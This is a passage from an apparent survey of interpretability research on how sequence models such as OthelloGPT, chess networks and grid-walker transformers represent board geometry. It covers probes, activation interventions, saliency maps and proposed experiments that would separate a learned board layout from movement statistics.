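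Researchers can examine the network's own weights without a probe. According to Beckmann and Queloz, Yuan and Søgaard found that the starting vectors of move tokens tend to cluster by the position of their squares. Nanda and colleagues report that the probes' "empty" directions point almost directly away from the vectors that OthelloGPT's first attention layer produces from the tokens of played moves, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86. An arrangement among the tokens could therefore carry over into how the network encodes which squares are empty. Ownership depends on captures, so an arrangement in how the network encodes it would need a separate explanation.

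### How much depends on compression

The square embeddings are arranged like the board only when the probe has too few dimensions to keep the squares apart. With 64 numbers per square, the probe does little more than relabel the linear probes' directions.

Lee and colleagues show this most clearly with the row-by-column version of their probe. When the embedding for each row and column has eight numbers, the eight row embeddings are almost exactly orthogonal to one another, and so are the column embeddings. Row 1 is then no more similar to row 2 than to row 8. The embeddings overlap only when they have fewer than eight numbers.

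A compressed probe has to let some squares overlap, so the contents of one square affect the reading for another. This does the least harm when the two squares usually have the same content. If b1 matches a1 most of the time, adding a little of b1 to the reading for a1 usually moves it in the right direction. Training will therefore tend to overlap such squares, which are often neighbours on an Othello board. Compression and correlated contents together could thus produce the 0.24 for random codes. On random boards, where the contents of squares are uncorrelated, compression produced nothing above chance.

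When the probe has all its dimensions, its orthogonal embeddings don't show whether OthelloGPT's directions have a geometry. This full-size probe reproduces the linear probes' directions almost perfectly, and those are the kind of directions that form a grid in Beckmann and Queloz's picture. Because the embeddings are orthogonal, any arrangement among the directions has to be in the map M instead.

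Two more measurements would help settle the matter. The first would repeat the comparison with random codes at many sizes, from 64 numbers per square downward, to see whether OthelloGPT's lead persists under light compression. Lee and colleagues report the gap score only for embeddings of 52 numbers. The second would apply the gap score to the probe directions, which lie in OthelloGPT's activation space and so have no separate parts to trade off. Correlated contents could still influence the probe directions, which could also differ from the directions in which the network writes.

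Lee and colleagues claim only that the linear directions can be factored into shared parts, and that these parts have some of the board's geometry. They don't claim that OthelloGPT computes tensor products or has separate sets of dimensions for squares and contents, and they leave how their embeddings relate to the network's mechanisms to future work. They also point out that a researcher must know what structure to look for before designing such a probe.

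### Missing measurements in chess

No published study appears to have made an equivalent measurement on a chess move-sequence model, although Karvonen's linear probes already supply the necessary directions. Chess would allow a more specific test than Othello. If the network arranged its codes by how pieces move, the directions for facts such as "bishop on c4" might be arranged along diagonals, and those for rooks along rows and columns. A single arrangement for all the pieces would instead suggest a general map of the board or the influence of some common statistic.

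A study of geometry in chess networks would need stronger controls than the ones for Othello. The squares e4 and e5 share a character in chess notation, so even an untrained network's input contains some geometry. The starting position also creates false geometry. Each side begins with eight pawns in a row, so squares in the same row have related contents for reasons unrelated to distance. Karvonen and colleagues excluded pieces on their starting squares when they measured how well features recover the board, because the presence of these pieces correlates with how far the game has progressed. A study of geometry would need a similar precaution.

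The closest existing work studies the vectors of moves, using methods that don't track the board and give two moves similar vectors when they tend to occur in similar contexts. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) applied one of these methods, GloVe, to expert games, treating each distinct move as a word. For the move "Qf7+", a queen giving check on f7, the seven closest vectors were all for queen checks on nearby squares, and none were captures. *You shall know a piece by the company it keeps* (2024) used a related method, word2vec, and plotted the results in two dimensions. Moves by the same piece tended to appear close together, except for rook moves.

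These results show that some closeness between squares can emerge from which moves occur near each other in a game, so a baseline for chess would have to include this effect along with the correlations between the contents of squares. The results don't show how a chess network represents its board, because the vectors represent moves rather than what occupies each square.

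## Training experiments that vary the world to be learned

All of OthelloGPT's training games come from one board with one set of rules, so it is hard to tell whether the arrangement of its square codes reflects the board's layout, the correlations between discs or the moves that tend to follow. Researchers can separate these influences by inventing a world, choosing which places connect, and training or prompting a network on sequences from it. Such experiments also help explain why distances between activation vectors should match distances in a world the network is never shown directly.

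### Similar futures, similar codes

The leading explanation for map-like activations is based on prediction. Near a network's output, activation vectors that lie close together produce similar predictions, so histories that require similar predictions can have similar vectors. If nearby places also lead to similar futures, the vectors will be arranged like a map. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) reviews several versions of this explanation, which differ in the probabilities they compare, such as those of the next token or of the whole future.

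The choice matters even on a 3-by-3 grid. Suppose a counter moves at random between squares that share a side, and a network reads the names of the squares it visits. From a1, the next square is a2 or b1, each with probability 1/2. From a2, it is a1, a3 or b2, each with probability 1/3. These lists have no square in common, so their cosine similarity is 0. Looking two steps ahead means adding the probabilities for the second step to those for the first:

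| Square compared with a1 | Steps away | Similarity, next step only | Similarity, next two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| a2 | 1 | 0 | 0.87 |
| b2 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| a3 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| b3 | 3 | 0 | 0.47 |
| c3 | 4 | 0 | 0.21 |

Each step changes the colour of the square, so neighbouring squares never share a next destination. Judged by the next step alone, a1 is therefore as unlike its neighbour a2 as it is unlike the opposite corner. A network could represent this next-step similarity perfectly and still put neighbouring squares far apart. Over two steps, neighbouring squares do share possible destinations, and similarity falls steadily with distance.

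### Random walks with a destination

The grid-walker researchers trained small transformers on walks across an unbounded square lattice. Each walk starts at the origin and takes 20 steps left, right, up or down. The network reads the directions of up to eight opening steps and predicts the next direction.

Every walk must finish at a set destination, so the probability of each move depends on the walker's position. For example, a walker that must return to the origin but is four squares to the right of it after six steps goes left 41% of the time, right 13%, up 23%, and down 23%. Without a set destination, each direction would always have probability 1/4.

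The researchers kept the lattice the same but varied the constraints:

- **One destination:** the walker returns to the origin.
- **Two destinations:** it finishes four squares to the left or right of the origin, with equal probability.
- **Obstacles:** it returns to the origin but can't enter the squares one and three places to either side.

In each version, the position and the number of steps taken determine the probabilities of all futures. Predicting only the next step requires less information. With the obstacles, for example, a walker at the origin or two squares to either side can only go up or down. All three positions have the same next-step probabilities, although their later futures differ.

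After the first attention layer, x/t, y/t and log t alone predicted the activations with an R² between 0.86 and 0.99, where x and y give the position and t is the number of steps so far. The researchers also compared how networks trained on different versions arranged the same states. Pairs of well-trained networks scored 0.95 to 0.97 on a measure that is 1 when two arrangements are identical apart from rotation and overall scale.

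The MLP layer then changed the arrangement to match each version's next-step probabilities. The similarity between networks for one destination and one-layer networks for obstacles fell from 0.82 to 0.43. After attention, the same transformer's code was close to the walker's position, but near its output the code was for the next step.

The attention head produces the first of these codes by averaging the vectors for all the steps so far, with about equal weight. Training puts the vectors for left and right at opposite ends of one axis, and those for up and down at opposite ends of another. The average is therefore the mean displacement per step, and a separate code for each step's place in the sequence supplies the time.

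A linear probe could also recover x/t, the share of steps to the right minus the share to the left, from an untrained layer that averaged four random vectors. But that average would also contain the share of steps that were horizontal, which doesn't help prediction once the position and time are known. Training removed this extra information, so predicting the activations from the three numbers is better evidence than the probe's success.

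The activations after attention also distinguished the three places with identical next steps. This can't help with later predictions in a one-layer transformer, because attention at later tokens uses the original moves, not these activations. The researchers attribute the extra information to the architecture, since averaging easily provides the position whether or not the next step depends on it.

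They also trained 60 recurrent networks, which update a single hidden state after each move. These predicted about as well, but the three numbers explained only 48% to 79% of the variation in their hidden states. Two networks can therefore make similarly good predictions with different geometries.

A map is easier to learn in this experiment than in Othello because the tokens are directions, which add up to the walker's position. OthelloGPT's tokens are names of squares, and it has to learn how those squares connect. The walker network also encodes position divided by time, x/t, rather than position alone. The squares two and six places to the right have the same x/t if the walker reaches them after two and six steps, so only the time code distinguishes them.

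### Words placed on a grid

A network can also form a map from its prompt, without changing its weights. Park, Lee and colleagues (*ICLR*, 2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "bird", at random on a 4-by-4 grid. They gave the language model Llama-3.1-8B a list of the words visited on a random walk across the grid, and averaged its recent activations for each word. As the list grew longer, a PCA plot of these averages came to resemble the grid.

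Park and colleagues measured the change with Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared distances between the vectors of neighbouring words, which falls as those vectors move closer together. They proved that if a set of vectors minimizes this energy without collapsing, its first two principal components give a standard drawing of the graph. One would therefore expect any process that pulls neighbours together to produce a grid-like picture.

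The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions improved sharply, and the researchers inferred that the new arrangement made the predictions possible. But *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* offers a simpler explanation. An induction circuit finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts the word that followed it. In a random walk, that word is always a neighbour of the current one. The circuit depends on previous-token heads, which add information about each word to the activations of the next one.

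These heads could produce the map as a side effect. The blog post's toy model started with a random vector for each word and added the average of its neighbours' vectors. One round of this produced a grid in a PCA plot. On the 3-by-3 grid, starting from orthogonal vectors, the same step gives a1 a similarity of 0.59 to a2, 0.18 to b2 and 0 to c3.

Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads cut the probability that the model gave to valid next words from about 0.90 to 0.40, but the grid remained. Switching off the 32 strongest previous-token heads cut the probability to about 0.30 and broke up the grid. Switching off random heads left the probability at about 0.85. The grid is therefore not enough for good predictions. These experiments don't establish whether it is necessary, because the previous-token heads contribute to both the grid and the predictions.

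The blog post acknowledges that the toy model doesn't explain why the grid appears only after many words. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) reports a result that copying also can't explain. With a long enough context, a model still favored valid neighbours when the researchers had withheld those transitions from the prompt. This evidence would be strongest if the prompt had also left out the reverse transitions, since a walk from b1 to a1 shows that the two connect.

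A random walk makes it hard to separate prediction from mixing, because the words that can come before a word are the same ones that can follow it. One-way connections would separate the two, because mixing in the previous word would make a word's vector resemble the vectors of words that lead to it, while predictive similarity would group words that lead to the same places.

A model can also form a map that it struggles to use. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, gave four open models a random walk, then examples of a rule such as "move two squares down". On the 4-by-4 grid, the models applied the rule to a new word correctly about 40% of the time. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates instead, some exceeded 75%. The models could therefore often follow the rule when they didn't have to rely on the map they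 had formed.

Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, raised accuracy on a similar task by adding solved examples from other grids, with the words in different places. A probe could recover which words were neighbours about equally well with or without the examples, but the part of the activations that encoded the map shifted to different directions. Removing this part did more damage, relative to removing the same number of random directions, when the prompt contained examples. The network can therefore rely on a map to different degrees even when a probe recovers it equally well.

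### Graphs stored in the weights

OthelloGPT learns its board over many games and stores what it learns in its weights. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of learning in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* by training transformers to memorize which nodes of a graph are connected. They contrast two kinds of memory. In associative memory, the nodes have unrelated vectors and a separate matrix stores the connections, much like Code A with a lookup table. In geometric memory, the arrangement of the vectors itself reflects the graph.

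Their main graph has a central node with many arms of equal length. When they trained a transformer only on pairs of connected nodes, the start and end of an arm never appeared together in training. Even then, the vector for the end of each arm came to resemble the vector for the start of the same arm more than those for other arms.

The arrangement was also useful for finding paths. The researchers trained networks on 75% of the arms to name the first node on the way from the centre to a given endpoint. On the remaining arms, accuracy reached 100% in some cases, with graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. Learning to follow the connections back one at a time should be very hard from the answer alone, but a network with a geometric memory only has to find which first node is most similar to the endpoint.

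Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested several obvious reasons for the geometry and rejected them:

| Proposed reason | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The task requires information about distant nodes | Geometry also appears when training covers only direct connections |
| The network has no room for a lookup table | The same design can learn one when the node vectors stay fixed |
| Training finds a lookup table more slowly | On small graphs, it takes about 2 training steps, compared with about 100 for the geometry |
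| Geometry saves a lot of space | On sparse graphs, a lookup table is at most twice as complex |

OthelloGPT doesn't need a compact code, because it was trained on a large number of games and has ample dimensions. It might still develop one, which weakens the argument that it wouldn't.

A partial explanation comes from a simpler network that scores each possible connection by the dot product of two node vectors. Training favors patterns that change slowly across the graph, so nodes near each other in the graph get similar vectors. Researchers don't yet know why deeper networks often learn a geometry rather than a lookup table.

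Some networks also learned a "zigzag" pattern, in which connected nodes lie far apart and nodes two steps apart lie close together. A vector has a high dot product with itself, so a network that relied only on slow patterns would predict that each node connects to itself. The zigzag corrects this error, and it usually disappeared when the researchers added self-connections to the data. On a board where steps follow rows and columns, the zigzag separates light squares from dark ones, as the next-step similarities do on the 3-by-3 grid.

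### Othello with different rules

*MetaOthello* changes the rules of the game but keeps OthelloGPT's architecture. In NoMidFlip, the legal-move rule stays the same, but a capture flips only the two outermost discs of an enclosed line. In DelFlank, players may place a disc next to any of their own, and enclosed discs leave the board instead of changing colour. The researchers trained networks on two versions, with 20 million games of each, and fitted separate probes for each version.

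The probe directions for ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in the early and late layers. For ordinary Othello and DelFlank, the similarity was about 0.67, but rotating one set of directions to best match the other raised it above 0.90 in most layers, well above the level for random directions. Editing the encoded board with one game's directions steered predictions in the other game nearly as well as editing it with that game's own directions. The networks therefore reused much of the same board encoding across rules.

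The encodings for the two games differed mainly where the rules led to different board contents. With NoMidFlip, the difference between the two encodings of a square closely followed how often its contents would differ under the two rules, with an R² of 0.95 in the last layer. The encodings for "empty" were almost identical, because a disc never leaves the board in either game.

In Iago, the version with scrambled move tokens, rotation aligns more than the probe directions. The researchers found a single rotation from the ordinary game's activations to Iago's. When they applied it to the activations from an ordinary game at any of the first seven layers, the network predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly. The later layers could therefore use the rotated board, though the rotation would also work if neither game's square codes formed a map.

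The researchers compared codes between games but did not measure whether neighbouring squares have similar codes within a game. Their variants would be suitable for testing this. NoMidFlip breaks up runs of one colour but leaves the lines that make a move legal unchanged. If neighbouring squares have similar codes mostly because their discs are the same colour, the similarity should be weaker in a NoMidFlip network. In DelFlank, a legal move depends on touching squares instead of whole lines, so adjacency should matter more, although captures still follow lines.

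### What the account predicts for Othello and chess

An Othello capture needs an unbroken run of opposing discs, so the contents of nearby squares on one line often affect the same move. Squares a knight's move apart are never in the same run, though they can affect the same move along different lines. Under the predictive account, nearby squares that share a line should therefore have the most similar codes. Lee and colleagues measured this pattern in OthelloGPT, but correlations between the contents of those squares could also produce it, so ordinary Othello is a poor test of the account.

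Chess gives more distinctive predictions. Imagine a single piece moving at random on an empty board, and compare its possible destinations from d4 with those from another square:

| Square compared with d4 | King | Rook | Bishop | Knight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d5, the next square up | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |
| e5, diagonal neighbour | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| e6, a knight's move away | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
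| h8, far corner on the same diagonal | 0 | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0 |

For a bishop, d4 is more similar to the distant corner h8 than to its diagonal neighbour e5, and its similarity to d5 is 0. For a knight, d4 and e6 are one move apart but have similarity 0, because every knight's move changes the square's colour. Over two moves, their similarity rises to 0.54, compared with 0.34 between d4 and e5 and 0.31 between d4 and d5. Squares a knight's move apart should therefore have similar knight codes only if those codes reflect more than the next move.

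Real games would blur these differences between pieces, since other pieces block lines, players don't move at random, and a chess network also has to predict captures and replies. Still, the bishop's possible moves would not easily explain a strong similarity between "bishop on d4" and "bishop on d5".

### Learning the space or learning the statistics

Changing how something moves through a world, but not the world's layout, can distinguish a code for the space from a code for the statistics of movement. Only the code for the statistics should change. In the walker networks, some layers changed and others stayed the same. In Park and colleagues' experiment, the map was wider in the middle of the grid, where the walk visited words more often, so its shape reflected the statistics of the walk as well as the layout.

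The distinction is clear if "statistics" means the probabilities of the next step. Three places in the obstacle world share those probabilities, so a code for the next step alone would represent all three the same way. The distinction largely disappears if "statistics" covers every possible future, because the futures differ between the three places and a network that tracked every future would have to distinguish the places too.

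The remaining question is whether the network can use the same code for predictions that its training or prompt didn't cover, such as a withheld connection or a rule for moving two squares. Correct predictions in these cases would be better evidence of a learned space than a neat grid would. Even then, a code that captures the connections might not reproduce straight-line distances.

OthelloGPT exists in two versions, one trained on random games and the other on championship games. Both sets of games use the same board and rules, but their move statistics are very different. Measuring both versions with the same probe and matched baselines would show whether the model's arrangement of the squares changes with the style of play.

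## Changing the encoded board and watching the moves

Interventions test whether a network uses what it encodes. Researchers change the activations while the network runs and observe the effect on its output. In a board game, they can use the rules to work out exactly what that effect should be. If OthelloGPT predicts moves from its encoded board, changing the encoded content of one square should make it predict the moves that are legal on the changed board. If the encoded board is only a by-product, the predictions should stay the same or get worse without matching the changed board.

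### One edit, step by step

Take the row with a black disc in column 1, white discs in columns 2 to 4 and nothing in column 5. On Black's turn, OthelloGPT encodes it as mine, yours, yours, yours, empty, and column 5 is a legal move. To make the network treat column 3 as empty, an experimenter would:

1. Run the network on the real list of moves and pause it after a chosen layer.
2. Take the activation vector at the latest move and add α times the "empty" direction for column 3, where the number α sets the strength of the edit.
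3. Run the next layer, add the direction again, and continue in this way to the end.
4. Compare the predicted moves with the moves that are legal on the edited board.

The gap in column 3 breaks the line, so Black can no longer play column 5. But Black can now play column 3, which encloses the white disc in column 2. If no other lines affect these two moves, a network whose predictions stayed the same after the edit would make two errors, predicting column 5 (a false positive) and omitting column 3 (a false negative).

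Changing column 3 to "mine" should instead leave column 5 legal, because the white disc in column 4 would then lie between column 5 and the new black disc. Each edit therefore has its own predicted result, which random damage to the network is unlikely to match.

Experimenters usually repeat the edit in later layers because the move list still describes the real game. Attention heads in those layers can bring back information from the unedited activations of earlier moves. Li and colleagues show a case in which the true colour of an edited disc reappeared one layer later, and stopped reappearing once they repeated the edit in further layers. Nanda and colleagues also found that an edit has to cover enough layers. They suggest that later layers may use older information still in the residual stream, or that the network may repair its own computation, as other researchers have seen in language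 models.

### Editing OthelloGPT

Li and colleagues made the first edits with their nonlinear probe, which has no single direction for "black" or "white". They therefore adjusted the activation vector by gradient descent:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L is the mismatch between the probe's output and the target board. Each step moves all 512 entries slightly in the direction that reduces the mismatch. The researchers applied the edit after each layer from the fourth to the eighth.

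Nanda and colleagues replaced this procedure with simple addition, using their "mine", "yours" and "empty" directions. Each average below comes from about 1,000 test cases and counts false positives plus false negatives:

| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, position reachable in play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Gradient descent, position unreachable in play | 2.59 | 0.06 |
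| Added direction, disc changes owner | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Added direction, disc erased | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Added direction, after move 30 | 1.99 | 0.11 |
| "Flipped" direction subtracted | 1.69 | 0.49 |

Both teams took the network's N highest-scoring moves, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board. Each illegal move in that set displaces a legal one, so it counts as two errors. An average of 0.10 errors therefore means that at most 5% of the test cases contained any error. The method is slightly lenient because N comes from the edited board, not from the network's output.

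The unreachable positions provide the strongest evidence. No legal game leads to them, so they never appeared in training, and the network can't have memorized which moves follow. Its later layers must work out the legal moves from the contents of the squares.

The last row shows the results of changing the direction that encodes which discs the latest move flipped. Subtracting this direction for one disc should undo its flip. This removed about 70% of the errors, compared with over 95% when the disc's owner was changed directly. The flip signal affects predictions, but changing it is a less reliable way to change the encoded board.

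Hazineh and colleagues compared the network's scores across all moves. They took a position with two possible next moves, gave the network the second, and edited its activations to encode the board that would have followed the first. If the network used the edited board, its scores should have matched those it normally gives after the first move. Over 50 games, the match improved most in the middle layers and early in the game. A network with four layers and one attention head per layer gave similar results to the full-size one, so this use of the board doesn't require a large model.

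Hazineh and colleagues suggest that late in the game, the network may rely on surface statistics instead of the encoded board. However, the error in Nanda and colleagues' experiment was low after move 30, so the network probably doesn't stop using the board altogether. The two results may differ because Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time, which leaves more of the original information in place.

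### Deleting chess pieces

Karvonen tested his chess networks by deleting a piece that the network was about to move. He subtracted the direction for that piece on that square, left the written record of the game unchanged, and sampled five moves. Across 5,000 positions, the percentages of legal moves were:

| Network | Legal on the edited board | Legal on the original board |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, no edit | 40.5% | 99.9% |
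| 16 layers, edited | 92.0% | 85.4% |
| 8 layers, no edit | 41.0% | 99.8% |
| 8 layers, edited | 90.4% | 81.8% |

The scores without an edit are low because the network often moves the deleted piece. The rise to 92% is impressive, but the edit may only have made the network less likely to move that piece. That would raise the score even if the network still treated the piece as blocking its square.

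The scores on the original board help rule this out. After the edit, 14.6% of the 16-layer network's moves were illegal on the original board, while 8.0% were illegal on the edited one. At least 6.6% of its moves must therefore have been legal only with the piece removed. Karvonen gives the example of a queen moving to the square that a deleted pawn had occupied. Without an edit, the network almost never made such moves.

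The edits were less precise than those in Othello. After Karvonen deleted a pawn on c2, his probes also detected the other pawns less clearly. The share of legal moves also depended on which layer he edited. In the smaller network, it was 41.0% without any edit, 85.5% after editing only the fifth layer, and 7.7% after editing only the first, so the first-layer edit must have damaged the network's predictions.

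### Structured edits and the choice of strength

Lee and colleagues used interventions to compare separate linear directions with their tensor product probe, which builds the code for each square and content from shared parts. To change a square s from one content to another, they changed the probe's grid of numbers B by

ΔB = r(s) (f(new) − f(old))ᵀ

where r(s) is the square embedding and the two f vectors represent the contents. They then calculated the smallest change to the activation vector that would produce this change in the grid, and added a scaled version of it at every layer.

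The researchers tested both kinds of edit on 1,000 held-out positions. Each edit changed a disc's owner or erased the disc, and they kept only edits that changed the set of legal moves. They counted a move as predicted if the network gave it a probability above 1%, so the network also had to get the number of moves right. Average errors were close to zero for linear edits and for tensor product edits, including a version with separate vectors for rows and columns. Errors stayed close to zero when the researchers edited several squares at once by adding the changes together.

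However, Lee and colleagues varied the strength of the edits. For each test position, they tried every combination of strengths from 0.25 to 2.5 in steps of 0.25, which gives 10 settings for one square, 100 for two and 1,000 for three. They don't explain how they chose among the results. If they kept the best setting for each position, the near-zero errors show that a suitable setting almost always exists, but not that someone could choose it without first checking the answer.

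When Karvonen used one intervention strength for all positions, 92% of moves were legal. Searching for a strength that worked for each move raised this to about 98%, which he treated as an upper bound. He also tried setting the strength automatically from the probe's reading of each position, but this did 1 to 2 percentage points worse than a fixed strength. The gain from searching therefore seems to have come from checking the moves.

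A search over strengths is unlikely to make an irrelevant direction work, because the result has to match a particular set of legal moves. Repeating the search with random directions would show how often one works by chance. The earlier edits also show that the network uses the encoded board. The search is a bigger problem for comparing the two kinds of edit, since it may bring both close to zero and hide a difference that a fixed strength would reveal.

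Lee and colleagues conclude that their probe captures causal mechanisms for predicting moves. Changes built from the probe's parts do affect the predictions in the right way, but 192 separate directions with no shared parts work just as well, so the edits give no reason to prefer a structured code. The similar results are unsurprising because the tensor product probe closely reproduces the linear probes' directions.

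### Which squares affect a move

Editing each square in turn shows which squares a prediction depends on. Li and colleagues call the result a latent saliency map. They record the probability p₀ that the network gives to a move, edit the content of square s, and record the new probability p(s). The saliency of the square is

S(s) = p₀ − p(s)

A large positive value means that changing the square makes the move much less likely. Colouring the board by these values shows which squares the prediction depends on.

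For the version of OthelloGPT trained on random games, the squares with high saliency are those that make the move legal. Beckmann and Queloz describe a map for the move C7, which is legal because it flips a white disc on D6. Only the squares needed for that capture have high saliency. In maps for the version trained on championship games, those squares also tend to have high saliency, but so do many others, including some far from the move. Li and colleagues think this makes sense because expert moves depend on the whole board.

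This interpretation is plausible, but the edits may also be less reliable in the championship version. Its nonlinear probe was much less accurate, and Karvonen reports that the same intervention techniques worked poorly on that version. An imprecise edit to one square could disturb the encoding of others and produce scattered saliency. Comparing these maps with maps made from edits of the same size in random directions would show how much of the scatter comes from the method.

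Hazineh and colleagues made a similar map using linear edits, and included moves that were illegal in the current position. Edits that would make such a move legal raised its score, while edits that would make a legal move illegal lowered it. Including illegal moves is a useful check because general damage to the network could lower a legal move's score, but would not usually raise the score of the particular illegal move that the edit would make legal.

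### Contents and arrangement

All these edits change what a square holds without changing how the codes for different squares relate to each other. After an edit to c4, for example, the network's codes for c4 and c5 are exactly as similar as before. The same edits would work in a network with Code A, which has no board-like arrangement. The edits therefore show that OthelloGPT uses the encoded board state, but not whether it uses a board-like arrangement of the codes.

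To respond correctly when column 3 becomes empty, the later layers must combine the contents of the right squares, and the saliency maps show that these squares lie in line with the move. But a network that stored each line separately in its weights, like the one with 960 pattern neurons, would produce the same predictions and maps.

More accurate edits of this kind wouldn't settle whether similarities between the squares' codes matter. If later layers can read each square without interference from the others, these similarities don't affect what those layers read. In a trained network, the similarities could matter if reading one square also picks up signal from others, or if some component reads a part that several codes share, such as one for "row 7". An experiment on board geometry has to look for effects like these.

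### Moving along a curve

Researchers have tried to test geometry more directly in networks that represent days, letters or physical positions. Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied how the language model Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" when researchers move its activations around this circle.

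They averaged the model's activations over questions with the same answer, which gave one point for each day, and fitted a smooth curve through the points. They then moved from one day's point to another's in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. At each step, they replaced the model's activation vector with the corresponding point and recorded the probability the model gave each possible answer.

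Probability passed from each day to the next in calendar order along the curve, but jumped between non-adjacent days along the straight line. Near the middle of the line, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day. The geometry of a circle helps explain this. If the days lie evenly on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line from Tuesday to Friday is only 0.22 from the centre. It is about 0.8 from the nearest days, Wednesday and Thursday, so it doesn't closely resemble any day.

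The researchers also fitted a curve through the model's output probabilities and compared distances along it with two distances between activations. The correlations were:

| Task | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

In a reverse experiment, researchers chose a path through the output probabilities and optimized the activations to produce it. The resulting activations followed the curve. Together, these results closely link the curve to the model's answers.

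But these results don't fully show that the model uses the circular arrangement. Suppose the seven days had orthogonal vectors, with no day closer to one than to another. A curve drawn through them in calendar order from Tuesday to Friday would still pass through Wednesday and Thursday, while a straight line would miss both. Distance along the curve would also still increase with the number of days. The contrast between the two paths shows that the model gives normal answers when its activations resemble ones it normally produces. To show that the similarities between days matter, researchers would need a further test, such as predicting where a left-out day should lie and checking the model's answer there.

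This also explains why straight-line edits work in Othello. The two paths between Tuesday and Friday end at the same point and differ only in between. An Othello edit changes a square directly from "yours" to "mine", with no ordered states between them, so the points along the way don't need to represent anything meaningful.

A physical position suits this kind of test better because it changes continuously. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026) describes a network that receives the current state of a car in a valley and an instruction to accelerate left or right, then predicts the next image. Its activations for different car positions lie close to a curve, with neighbouring positions next to each other. When the researchers moved the activations along a curve fitted to them, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly over the hills. When they moved the activations in straight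 lines, the image became garbled or the car jumped to another place.

In the public demonstration of this result, Goodfire produces the displayed frames by blending the images for the 20 nearest real states, according to the caption. A blurred frame therefore shows that a point is far from any real state, whatever the network does with that point. The evidence about the network comes from the images it predicted, not from the blur.

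A study of a counting task by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) suggests how a network might compute with a curve. Goodfire describes the representation of characters in a line of text as a smooth curve, and Lee and colleagues report that such curves can line up to produce high attention scores. An attention score is the dot product of two vectors after the attention head's weights have transformed them. If the score depends on how far apart two positions are on their curves, the head responds to a relation between positions. Evidence of such a response is closer to what would be needed to support a claim about board geometry.

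### A comparable test for a board

An Othello network must encode the contents of 64 squares together, whereas a car has only one position at a time. Othello discs also never slide from one square to the next. The experimenter can do the equivalent of moving along a curve by leaving out one square and using the arrangement of the other squares to find its code.

Suppose the left-out square is d7. An experimenter could train the row-by-column version of Lee and colleagues' probe on the other 63 squares, using a vector of fewer than eight numbers for each row and each column. The probe would learn the vector for row 7 from the other squares in that row, and the vector for column d from the other squares in that column. Multiplying the two vectors would give a predicted code for d7. The experimenter could then use this code to change the disc at d7 and count the errors in the network's predicted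 moves.

In a network with Code A, this edit would fail because the other 63 squares provide no information about the direction for d7. The edit should work if the square codes are built from shared row and column parts with few enough dimensions. A partial success would show how much of the code for one square can be predicted from the codes for the rest.

The experimenter would need to choose the strength of the edit using other squares and positions, then keep it fixed. Repeating the experiment with squares randomly assigned to rows and columns would show whether the real board gives better predictions than an arbitrary 8-by-8 grid. Edits built from the ordinary linear probe for d7 would show the best result to expect.

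Even if the first experiment succeeded, it would not show whether the arrangement itself helps the network, because later layers could respond to the predicted code for d7 and still use a separate pattern for every line. A second experiment could examine learning in two copies of the network. The experimenter would leave one unchanged and stretch the residual stream of the other until the square codes were orthogonal, while keeping every prediction the same.

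Both copies would then get the same further training on a changed rule, with examples from only some of the board's lines. The copies would start with identical predictions but could learn differently, because ordinary gradient descent depends on how a network stores its information. If the original copy extended the new rule to neighbouring lines more readily, the likely reason would be the arrangement of its codes. This would show that the arrangement helps the network learn, even if the finished network could work without it.

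None of the Othello and chess experiments described above includes this kind of test. Beckmann and Queloz write that showing how the network uses its board-like structure "awaits further investigation". Wurgaft and colleagues came closest when they applied their method to graphs that a language model learns from its prompt, a task similar to the one in which Park and colleagues placed words on a grid. But the model learned the connections from a single prompt and, unlike OthelloGPT, didn't have to track the contents of every square.

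## How move-sequence models compute with the encoded board

Editing the encoded board changes the moves OthelloGPT predicts, so its later layers must combine the contents of squares that lie on the same line. The network could store the lines in how the codes for the squares are arranged, so that one general operation finds any line, or in separate weights that link the squares on each line. The parts of the computation that researchers have traced mostly use separate weights, but about half of the neurons in the best-studied layer remain unexplained.

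### From a list of moves to a board

The easiest step is finding which squares hold a disc, because the network only has to check which squares appear in the move list. Attention heads in the first layer do this by copying information about earlier moves into the latest move's residual stream. Nanda and colleagues found that a probe for whether a square is empty was 76.8% accurate before this copying and 98.9% accurate immediately after it.

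Some of these heads copy only from the moves of the player about to move, and others only from the opponent's. They do this by attending to every second move in the list, which gives the network the original owner of each disc. This may be why predictions get worse after a forfeited turn, which breaks the alternation.

The current owner of a square is harder to compute because captures change it. An ordinary program would compute the board after each move from the board after the previous one. A transformer can't do this, because each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed for previous moves. The board after move 19 is finished too late in the network to help compute the board after move 20. Nanda and colleagues note that updating move by move would take up to 60 layers, and OthelloGPT has eight.

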